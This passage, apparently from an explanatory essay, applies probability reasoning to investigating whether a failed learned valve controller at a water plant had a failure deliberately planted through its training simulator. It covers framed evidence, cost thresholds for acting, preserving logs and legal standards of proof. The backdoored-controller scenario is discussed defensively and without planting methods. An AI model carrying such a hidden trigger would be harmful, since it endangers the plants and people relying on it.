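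Evidence that seems to identify the culprit may have been planted to frame them. Suppose the altered drain rate carries the digital signature of an engineer at the supplier. If the engineer made the change, there is perhaps a 50% chance that they signed it with their own key. If an outsider made it, the signature would be there only if they had stolen the key, say 5% of the time, so the signature favours the engineer's guilt by a factor of 10. But if the main alternative is a colleague who has access to the key and wants the engineer to be blamed, the signature might be there 50% of the time or more, which lowers the factor to 1 or below.

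The value of a trace therefore depends on how many other people could have left it. A name in a code comment proves almost nothing. A record that the plant's owner received and stored before the overflow is harder to fake. Investigators can also look for details that someone framing the engineer would probably have missed, such as whether the engineer's computer was on at the time. As in Illinois, the simplest check is to ask the engineer, once investigators have copied any records the engineer could delete.

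### How much evidence each decision needs

No single level of proof suits every decision. If wrongly acting on a suspicion costs C, and failing to act on a true one costs L, acting is worthwhile when the probability of sabotage exceeds

p = C / (C + L)

The owner needs no evidence of sabotage to isolate the controller that failed, because it has already flooded a basin and an undertrained policy could do so again. The formula helps decide what to do with controllers elsewhere that share the policy or its simulator. Suppose running 20 other plants on their old controllers for a month costs $50,000, and a triggered failure across them would cost $10 million. The threshold is then about 0.5%. In the earlier table, the 1% chance of planting is high enough to justify switching to the old controllers and the 0.2% chance is not, although the risk of an accidental failure at those plants might still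 justify it.

The owner should copy the access logs, code and saved policies at the first suspicion of sabotage, since this takes little effort. The intruders at Petro Rabigh began deleting evidence as soon as they knew about the investigation. A saboteur at the supplier could do the same if the owner questions the supplier before securing copies.

The owner also needs little evidence of sabotage to warn other sites, provided that the warning does not claim sabotage. The owner can report that the valve opens fully at 3.1 metres, 40 litres a second and 68°C, and that the cause is unknown. Other operators can act on that whether or not someone planted the failure. The Oldsmar case supports this approach. A director at the water industry's information-sharing centre told CyberScoop that the weaknesses found at the plant were still typical of the sector, even if some details of the incident had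 changed. The joint warning mistakenly presented the intrusion as established, but most of its advice would have been sound without an intruder because it dealt with weaknesses such as outdated operating systems and desktop-sharing software. For a learned controller, it would be safer to send the warning privately at first, because an attacker could use the readings to trigger the failure.

A lawsuit needs more evidence, but it may not need proof of sabotage. In English and American civil courts, a claimant generally must show that its account is more likely true than not. With a 30% recurrence rate, the retraining leaves a 99% probability that one of the replaced ingredients was faulty, by accident or design. That could support a claim that the supplier delivered a defective simulator, if further tests identified the simulator as the faulty ingredient. A claim that the supplier sabotaged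 it would start from a probability of 1%. If the recurrence rate were 5%, even the claim of a defect would fail on this evidence, because undertraining would still be the most likely explanation.

A public accusation of sabotage should need the most evidence, since a false one can ruin a company or an engineer and is hard to take back. If the owner will accept one false accusation in a hundred, the odds of sabotage have to reach 99 to 1. The odds after the retraining are 1 to 100, so the further evidence would need a combined likelihood ratio of 9,900. The unapproved edit, the deleted log entry and the maintenance code together have a ratio of 900. They would justify calling the police and hiring a lawyer, but about one in ten accusations based on evidence that strong would be false.
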